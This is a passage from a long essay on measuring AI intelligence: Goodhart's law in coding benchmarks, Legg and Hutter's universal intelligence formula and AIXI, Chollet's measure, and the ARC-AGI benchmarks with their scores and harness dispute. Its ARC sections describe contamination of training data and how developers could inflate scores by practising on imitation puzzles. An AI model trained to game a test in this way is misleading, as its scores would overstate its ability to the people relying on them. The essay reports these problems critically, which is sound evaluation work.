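A defender of measurement can reply that each of these failures has led to a better test. OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench, then looked for a harder replacement, and now uses AI agents to find faulty tests much faster than people could. Newer benchmarks also score more of the job. TestingCatalog's *Scale Labs debuts new Refactoring Leaderboard* describes one in which agents must reorganise a large program without changing what it does, and remove leftover code. If AI judges become reliable enough to reward good documentation and readable code, as METR considers possible, developers could train models for those qualities too.

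The trend supports the part of this reply about the work itself. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which is judged by people, rose more than eightfold in about a year. In METR's study, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest, little more than a year apart. The share that maintainers accepted rose about 10 points a year more slowly, but still by nearly 20 points a year.

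The same figures give no sign that the gap is closing. The gap would widen if acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but METR calls its evidence for this weak. The difference in pace shrinks to about 4 points, with a large margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that were the best when released. For one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. Replacement tests have also been losing their usefulness faster. OpenAI relied on SWE-bench Verified for 18 months but recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only five.

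The freelance projects also fit poorly with a strict version of Wei's rule. Human evaluators are far too slow and expensive to supply the millions of scores that training needs, yet the models improved quickly at work that only people could judge reliably. Training on similar tasks with automatic checks may have improved their freelance work, and better harnesses helped. Models still do much better on coding benchmarks than on freelance projects, as a looser version of the rule would predict, but the projects also require drawing, listening and using unfamiliar software. Project length does not seem to be the obstacle, because the models succeeded at least as often on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones.

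## Universal intelligence: a formula for general intelligence

Software tests miss part of a programmer's job, and a better test usually misses something else. Twelve years before Chollet called for a precise measure, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defined intelligence as the score on a test of every possible task, which would leave nothing out. The definition applies to a fly as well as to a superhuman machine and needs no human judges, but nobody can calculate the score.

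Legg and Hutter condensed the roughly 70 definitions they had collected into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part of it mathematically.

### From a sentence to a sum

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. This is the usual framework of reinforcement learning. It resembles training a dog with treats, because nobody has to explain the goal in words.

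In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

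- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. They may involve chance, as the coin game does.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost always have a high one.
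- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so the weights cannot all be equal. Legg and Hutter chose them to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward the use of Occam's razor.

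By this definition, Deep Blue is hardly intelligent. It would do very well in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and fail nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a trivial program would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had brought reward and usually repeating the best one.

The score does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Slow learning does lower the score, because an agent misses out on reward while it is still finding out what to do. Chollet, by contrast, defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

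### A world of three environments

Suppose only three environments existed, A, B and C, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits respectively. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in the others, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Description | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |

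The specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, so it wins by only 0.025.

Now suppose that a different reference machine needs 3 bits to describe A and only 1 bit to describe C. Although neither agent has changed, the specialist's score drops to 0.125. The generalist's score stays at 0.525, because it does equally well everywhere, so its lead grows to 0.4.

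The choice of machine can also change the agents' ranking. A slightly weaker generalist, with 0.55 in every environment, would score about 0.48. It would lose to the specialist on the original machine and beat it easily on the other.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had described the best possible agent, AIXI, before he and Legg wrote down the measure. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it plans for a weighted mixture of all of them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the mixture in a form that amounts to this:

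ξ(perceptions, given actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(perceptions, given actions)

Each ν is a possible environment, which gives a probability to whatever the agent might perceive after its actions, and w(ν) is the weight of that environment. In the simplest version, w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), the same weight as in the intelligence formula. AIXI then repeats three steps:

1. It compares each environment's predictions with what has happened so far, and shifts its belief towards those that predicted well. In the three-environment world, an event that is impossible in A but certain in B and C would rule out A and leave B twice as likely as C.
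2. It works out the total reward it can expect from every possible plan, allowing for what it would learn along the way.
3. It takes the opening action of the best plan and observes the result.

AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, so nobody has to program curiosity into it. It has the highest average score but does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a man offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time. You get each note if you say yes, and by the thirteenth you have learned always to say yes. But if you say yes to the thirteenth, he shoots you. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive by saying no, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what anyone could have known.

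No computer can run AIXI exactly or calculate an agent's Υ. Finding an environment's K requires checking whether any shorter program describes it. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. Even with every K known, considering all possible futures in all possible environments would be far too slow to be practical.

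Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, which they distinguish from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. A test that contains everything is a good defence against Goodhart's law because nobody can game it, but nobody can use it to choose between two programs either.

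Theorists are still extending AIXI. It considers only computable environments, but a world that contains AIXI is not computable, so it can't reason about itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version for agents that are part of a world they share with others. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with more general goals. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines an agent that predicts its future reward without modelling the environment.

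### Turning the definition into a test

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) describe MC-AIXI, a program they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. One of them, David Silver, later led the work on AlphaZero. MC-AIXI samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. According to *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), it also replaces the mixture of all environments with context tree weighting, a method borrowed from data compression that predicts what comes next from the most recent part of the history.

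Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, then approximated the score. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. The test works as follows:

1. A computer generates a program by choosing symbols at random until it reaches an end marker. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments automatically get more weight and nobody has to calculate K.
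2. The agent interacts with the program for a fixed number of turns, up to 100,000. The program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. If it runs for more than 1,000 steps in any turn, the test discards it, which gets round the problem of programs that never stop.
3. The test runs each program a second time with all rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.
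4. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over many programs, usually 10,000.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. In the longest runs, the agents ranked as expected, with random actions at the bottom, increasingly capable versions of a standard learning method in the middle, and MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its advantage, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score.

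These results show that the approximation works roughly as the theory predicts. As Legg and Veness acknowledge, this doesn't mean it measures intelligence, because the only check was whether the ranking matched what they already believed. The programs were also unlike anything people want a machine to handle. Programs with fewer than five symbols were dull, and many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

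### Twenty people against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a related test to twenty PhD students and university staff. Each person moved a marker around a small network of three to nine cells. Two other symbols, called Good and Evil, followed repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards, respectively, in the cells they visited. Players had to work out which symbol was which and then follow Good. Each person played seven games, with 350 moves in all.

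A simple learning program called Q-learning did the same. It keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation. Q-learning averaged a reward of 0.259 per move and the people averaged 0.237, on a scale where random play averages zero. The difference was not statistically significant. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, and the link between complexity and lower scores was stronger for Q-learning.

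The conditions favoured the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations in similar games, and it started each game afresh, whereas people could confuse one game with the last. But the researchers did not think these advantages explained the result. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that their test was probably not general enough. Legg and Veness blamed the environments, which came from a restricted family with simple random patterns instead of from all possible programs.

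Both explanations are reasonable, but they show that researchers were still using intuition to judge measures that were supposed to improve on it. Legg and Veness were encouraged when the AIQ ranked agents in the expected order, but researchers doubted this test because it scored people level with a table of numbers. Legg and Hutter had suggested in 2007 that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because the brain is specialised for human senses. If so, a low human score could be correct, but few people would then accept the score as a measure of intelligence.

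### Dependence on the reference machine

The toy example shows the most serious technical objection, which is that an environment's weight depends on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so switching computers changes K by at most the interpreter's length. Each added bit of K halves an environment's weight, so an interpreter of only 20 bits could change that weight by a factor of about a million, even though mathematicians often treat the interpreter's length as a minor constant.

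Legg and Hutter admitted that they had found no elegant solution, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that without this restriction, if the measure uses a different machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable way of behaving, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

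Suppose, for example, that we deliberately choose a reference machine whose shortest program describes a world with two buttons. An agent in that world gets full reward if it always presses the left button and none if it ever presses the right. If every other world needs a much longer program, the left-button world has nearly all the weight, so an agent that only presses left gets an almost perfect score.

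*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a bad choice of weights for AIXI can stop it from ever learning to act optimally, and that adding exploration can alleviate this. However, exploration improves only the agent, and the measure still depends on somebody's choice of machine.

One reply is that nobody would choose a perverse machine. Legg and Veness made small changes to their machine, BF, such as using more symbols and swapping the order of reward and observation, and the results were qualitatively the same. BF was also the first machine they tried, so they had not searched for one that gave sensible results. But they only tested variations on this one machine, and they expected larger differences to matter, since a machine resembling a list-based programming language would favour agents good with lists.

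Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes using a language model as the reference machine instead. A program is an instruction in ordinary language, and its length is its surprisal in bits, computed from the probabilities the model assigns in next-word prediction. To this he adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes in carrying out the instruction, so 1,024 tokens add 10 bits. Unlike K, this quantity includes running time, which makes it computable in principle.

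In the test, AI systems must continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A program for a minimal machine like BF would have to spell out every name, but a language model needs only the instruction "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Hernández-Orallo's software generates each sequence from a rule, so it already has the answer and can estimate the difficulty before anyone solves the puzzle. It also rejects sequences that a second, equally simple rule would continue differently.

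He gave the test to twelve language models, using a fairly small model as the reference machine. The models did worse on puzzles with higher estimated difficulty (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their ability on the test correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. This is more direct evidence of validity than the AIQ had. But the puzzles don't involve acting in an environment, which Legg and Hutter considered essential. The choice of reference machine is also less arbitrary only because the model has human culture built in, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favoured no culture or species.

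### The No Free Lunch debate

Chollet rejects universality as a goal, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It holds that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A similar result holds for prediction. If all sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, the next digit after 0, 0, 0, 0 is as likely to be 0 as 1, and the same applies after any other beginning, so no prediction method can do better on average than random guessing.

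Legg and Hutter reply that their measure gives simpler environments more weight. A program that prints zeros forever is very short, so the all-zero sequence has a large weight, and an agent that predicts another 0 does better on average than one that predicts a 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this weighting.

Chollet notes that the theorem assumes equal weights and that problems in our universe are not distributed that way. He argues more broadly that any system that does better than chance must suit some range of problems more than others. This includes people, who are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. He concludes that a useful measure should cover a stated set of tasks, and he chooses tasks that people care about.

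The reply about simplicity does not answer this, because agents that score well on the formula are also specialised, for environments with short descriptions on the reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score. In an ordinary text file, 100 bits is about twelve characters. Hardly any work people do for a living can be described that briefly unless the reference machine already contains a great deal of knowledge.

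Economists and statisticians who study decisions also have doubts about the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) notes that the formula still works as a measure with a smaller set of environments E. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers limiting the formula to tasks of present or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Such a limit would bring the formula close to Chollet's position, and the hard part would then be deciding which tasks to include.

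### Why so few engineers aimed at it

Legg and Hutter both helped write *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report released nineteen years after they published the formula. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that modern AI is arguably not driven mainly by their theory, and compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately show how to build an engine. The comparison also fits because engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. The report doesn't use the score literally, and describes human-level AI informally as a system that roughly matches the median person on most mental tasks.

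One obvious reason is that nobody can calculate Υ, so researchers aiming at it would have had no measure like the word error rate for checking whether a change had helped. That can't be the only reason, because computers can calculate both the AIQ and scores for the Hutter Prize, yet few engineers aimed at those either. Neither led directly to something people wanted. A company could sell a better speech recogniser, but there was no market for agents that did well in random BF programs. Next-word prediction was just as abstract a target, but it came with a vast supply of text and produced systems that were useful long before they were perfect.

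The formula may have influenced AI research indirectly. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and some of its early programs learned to play many different Atari games from rewards, which resembles achieving goals in a wide range of environments. But reinforcement learning is much older than the formula, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

The theory may also explain, after the fact, why large language models succeeded, though it did not lead to that success. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of the predictor inside AIXI, and that adding planning would bring the model closer to a general agent. They call these arguments incomplete.

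This counts against Chollet's thesis that definitions are among the strongest drivers of science, at least for definitions without a usable test. It does not refute his explanation of AI's narrow successes, which is that researchers could measure progress as well as define the goal. It is more of a problem for his advice, because every workable version of the formula has had to leave out most environments, and the mathematics did not determine which ones to keep.

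## ARC-AGI: a test of general intelligence used as a target

Chollet also had to choose which tasks to keep, and he chose those that people can learn. Legg and Hutter's score adds up reward no matter how much a system knew at the start, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge, its practice and the novelty of the tasks. His 2019 paper included a set of puzzles to test this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI after "artificial general intelligence". It comes as close as any test to a trial of Chollet's advice. Researchers have competed for prizes on it since 2020, and four leading AI companies reported their scores on it in 2025.

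### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet names three levels of generalisation: local (new examples of a known task), broad (a whole field, such as driving) and extreme (entirely new kinds of task). He uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks within human experience. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, because its search already covers every position it could face.

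It also matters whether a situation is new to the system's developers or only to the system. In the 1960s, T. G. Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the program. Chollet therefore wants to test "developer-aware" generalisation, using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before.

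### The formula

For a chosen range of tasks, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every course of training, C, after which the system can solve the task.

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value somebody places on reaching it. A task that doesn't matter to people can have a value of zero.
- p(C) is the probability of that course of training. A system that learns the task only half the time gets about half the credit.
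- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing after we combine the system's starting state with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

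Chollet measures all three shares in lengths of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that produces the solution S, and let H(S | X) be the length when that program can use X for free. Then

P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | start, training program) / H(S)

and E adds up, over all the steps of training, how much each new piece of data could shorten the program still needed, again divided by H(S). His text describes GD as the share of the solution that the training program explains. His equation gives the share it leaves unexplained, which is what his argument requires.

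Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty (GD) with labelled numbers. Suppose a system is trained on two examples, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both examples and gave each new number the label of the nearest one would succeed. GD measures how much information a solution needs beyond the simplest rule in order to handle such unexpected cases.

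### Equal skill, unequal experience

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and ω and θ are both 1. Two systems, Quick and Slow, always learn to solve the task. Each starts with 200 bits of the solution, so P = 0.2. The lessons contain another 300 bits, and the system must supply the remaining 500, so GD = 0.5.

Quick absorbs the lessons the first time, so its experience is 0.3. Slow absorbs nothing until the sixth time. The formula counts relevant information again each time a system fails to absorb it, so Slow's experience is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8.

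Quick: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0

Slow: 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25

Any test of finished skill would rank them equal, but by this formula Quick is four times as intelligent. A third system, whose developers had written 900 of the 1,000 bits into it, would score at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, even if it needed no training. Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by raising P and by leaving less for the system to work out.

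Chollet's measure can't be calculated because, like Legg and Hutter's score, it depends on the length of the shortest possible program. Chollet suggested that researchers use a computable approximation of the measure as their objective function, and he offered ARC as a first attempt at a benchmark in the same spirit.

### An ARC puzzle

Each ARC task shows about three examples, each a pair of input and output grids made of squares in up to ten colours. In one task, every input contains a red shape some distance from a blue one, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then sees a new input and has to draw the output, choosing its size and the colour of every square. An attempt fails if even one square is wrong. The original rules allowed three attempts, and later rules allow two.

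Every task follows a different rule. Chollet had most of them made by hand, because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. He tried to limit the knowledge they require to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions about the world that people seem to have from birth or very early childhood:

- objects hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact;
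- some objects pursue goals;
- small numbers can be counted, compared and added;
- shapes can be symmetrical, inside one another, larger or smaller, turned or moved.

The tasks contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Chollet published 800 of the first 1,000, 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 private. Later versions have two hidden sets. Organisers use the semi-private one to test commercial models over the internet, which carries some risk of leaks, and the fully private one for the contests.

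ARC controls some of the quantities in the formula but measures none of them. It lists the priors, but a system may have others. It fixes the number of examples in each task, but not how much a system has practised on similar puzzles. Chollet had no figure for generalisation difficulty and planned to estimate it from people's results. Since the score is the percentage of tasks solved, Quick and Slow could still get the same score.

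Chollet knew of a more direct measure than ARC. A test-taker could keep asking for examples and feedback until it solved new ones reliably, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. He acknowledged that nobody had established ARC's validity. He conjectured that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess, which had not been met.

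### From 20% to above 90%

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations, and programs of this kind dominated for the next three years. Language models grew much larger over those years but remained poor at ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, says that even the models of March 2026 did poorly if they answered without reasoning first.

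Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the organisation that runs the contests. In 2024 it offered more than $1 million in prizes, and the best entry scored 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was not entered in the contest, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

| Version | Released | Human results | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
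| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved each task | 3.0% (May 2025) | Above 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two people solved each game | 0.5% (spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but combined more rules in each task. People took an average of about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 a task, but the grand prize required 85%. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task. The company Poetiq then added software that made the model check and revise its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 a task, about 38 times as much.

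The table's human results for ARC-AGI-2 come from tests in which between two and ten people tried each task. The organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved, so "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two people solved each task. A typical person would not solve them all.

### Models that recognised the test

ARC's data files store grids as digits, which ARC's display shows as colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The researchers conclude that its training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material.

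This contamination differs from the memorised repairs in SWE-bench because the private tasks can stay secret while a model becomes familiar with everything else about the test. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could cause this. A model invents puzzles in ARC's style, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a private task may closely resemble one the model has practised. Developers could then use extensive practice to give a model skill at the test, which Chollet had designed ARC to prevent.

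The colour code proves that the model had been exposed to ARC, but not that the exposure raised its score. ARC's public tasks had been online for years, along with code and discussions about them, so a model trained on much of the web could have picked up the colours without special practice. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with the format helped, but they admit that they don't know how much, or whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate.

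If high scores on the coloured grids had come from a general ability to learn new rules, some of that ability should have carried over to puzzles in a different format.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier.

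The foundation published 25 of the games, which it made easier than the rest, and kept the other 110 for its two hidden sets. The hidden games use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less. To check that two games differed, the designers asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

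The score depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level on their first try. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25% on that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the levels are weighted 1 to 5 in order. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, then gets stuck, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 10% for the game. A person who got equally far at the normal pace would score 40%, so a low score can result from finishing levels slowly as well as from failing to finish them.

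A model that is more efficient than people earns a small bonus. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the limit as 115% per level, although its printed formula squares the 1.15 and would allow 132%. The rules were stricter at the launch in March 2026, when models were compared with the second-best of ten human players and could not earn a bonus, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score was 0.37% then and 0.50% in the paper's April revision.

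Counting actions brings the benchmark closer to Chollet's formula, because an action is a unit of experience with the game. In the earlier example, Slow would now lose to Quick. But the score still doesn't account for priors. It also doesn't count thinking, so a model may write thousands of words of reasoning between two moves without penalty.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games played by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, but it never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule.

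Models that could do well on ARC-AGI-2 therefore failed almost completely in a new format, which counts against Chollet's conjecture about what an ARC solver could do. However, the games also require memory over hundreds of moves, and OpenAI soon argued that the test setup had prevented models from keeping that memory.

### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes each new screen to the model, returns the model's move and controls how much of the past the model can see. The foundation wanted its harness to be as plain as possible, because a clever one can contain the developers' own solution. The foundation had seen Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on one game with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

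OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected that the plain harness itself affected the results. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the brief accompanying notes. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

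OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it used the easier public games, on which the foundation refuses to report official results. But a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and OpenAI didn't design the settings for ARC. It uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, so they don't contain a solution to the games, as a custom harness might.

The foundation now reports both kinds of result. With its Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it can also keep its hidden reasoning and summarise long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

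Those are the best results for each harness, and they come from different settings for how long Astra thinks. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Two settings lower, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. The model was the same in each pair, so the gap of about 36 to 45 points depended on what it could remember.

The choice of harness depends on the purpose of the test. The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, and the foundation thinks a true general intelligence should manage with its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness shows what customers can expect from the product. Even the lower score is far above the 0.5% scored in the spring, so the dispute is only about the size of the advance.

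### How Astra compared with people

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum thinking time, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need more exploration than people, and concedes that this did not happen. Once Astra had understood a game, it played efficiently. It kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

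Astra's thinking was expensive. The 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra learns in fewer actions than people do, but at a much higher cost.

The human baseline also leaves out people who gave up. For each game, the foundation tested ten members of the public and required only two of them to finish it. From the published records, OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. If that is right, Astra probably beat the average tester even with the Standard harness, since its 62.7% came from harder games. A score of 100% is therefore what a strong player would get, and the foundation's statement that people can solve every game makes the gap between AI and most people in early 2026 look wider than it was.

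### Did the target steer research?

As Chollet had hoped, the contests drew attention to several unusual ideas.

One approach is test-time training, which won in 2024 and 2025. Ordinarily, a network's weights stay fixed once training ends. In test-time training, the program takes a network already trained on many puzzles, trains it further on the few examples in the new one, and answers with this specialised copy. This suits ARC, where no two tasks share a rule, and it made deep learning competitive on a benchmark that Chollet had thought no existing machine learning could solve.

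Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the main theme of 2025. In this loop, a language model writes a program that might turn each input into its output, runs it on the examples, and uses the errors to revise it. It repeats this until the program produces the right output for every example. Test-time training is the same kind of loop, but it revises a network's weights instead of a program.

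The contests also rewarded very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. It improves a draft answer in up to 16 rounds, and it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of that one puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a home computer's graphics card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. Vakde measured the score himself, on the public tasks. He says he chose ARC because he wants to find out how little data a system needs to learn, and because its puzzles are few and cheap to work with.

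The 2025 contest attracted 90 papers, almost twice as many as the year before, which is good evidence that ARC influenced what independent researchers worked on. But the contest entries did not get the highest scores. The best one solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini with Poetiq's software solved 54%, although at about 150 times the cost per task and on a different hidden set.

The largest gains came from models that reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* traces these models to the discovery in 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps. Companies had many reasons besides ARC-AGI to develop them, including mathematics and the market for coding tools. The foundation claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to identify the arrival of such reasoning precisely, but that would not show that the benchmark caused it.

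The games in ARC-AGI-3 show the same pattern. In June 2026, Tufa Labs won the benchmark's first interim prize with a fairly small open model that explores each game by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize reports that handmade tools made the team's results worse, and that the gains came from better general models and from giving the model images as well as text.

The timing also weakens the case that the target drove progress. ARC-AGI-1 existed for five years, most of them with cash prizes on offer, before scores passed 50%, and by then the available models and methods had changed. As with protein structure prediction, the measure helped people recognise and copy good ideas but did not supply what those ideas needed. Large companies may have aimed at ARC more than they have said, as the colour code suggests, but if they practised on imitation puzzles, the target drew effort towards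 the test rather than general intelligence.

### What a near-perfect score means

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, before the scores rose, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months. OpenAI's president has spoken of an AGI era. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI, and notes that it said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

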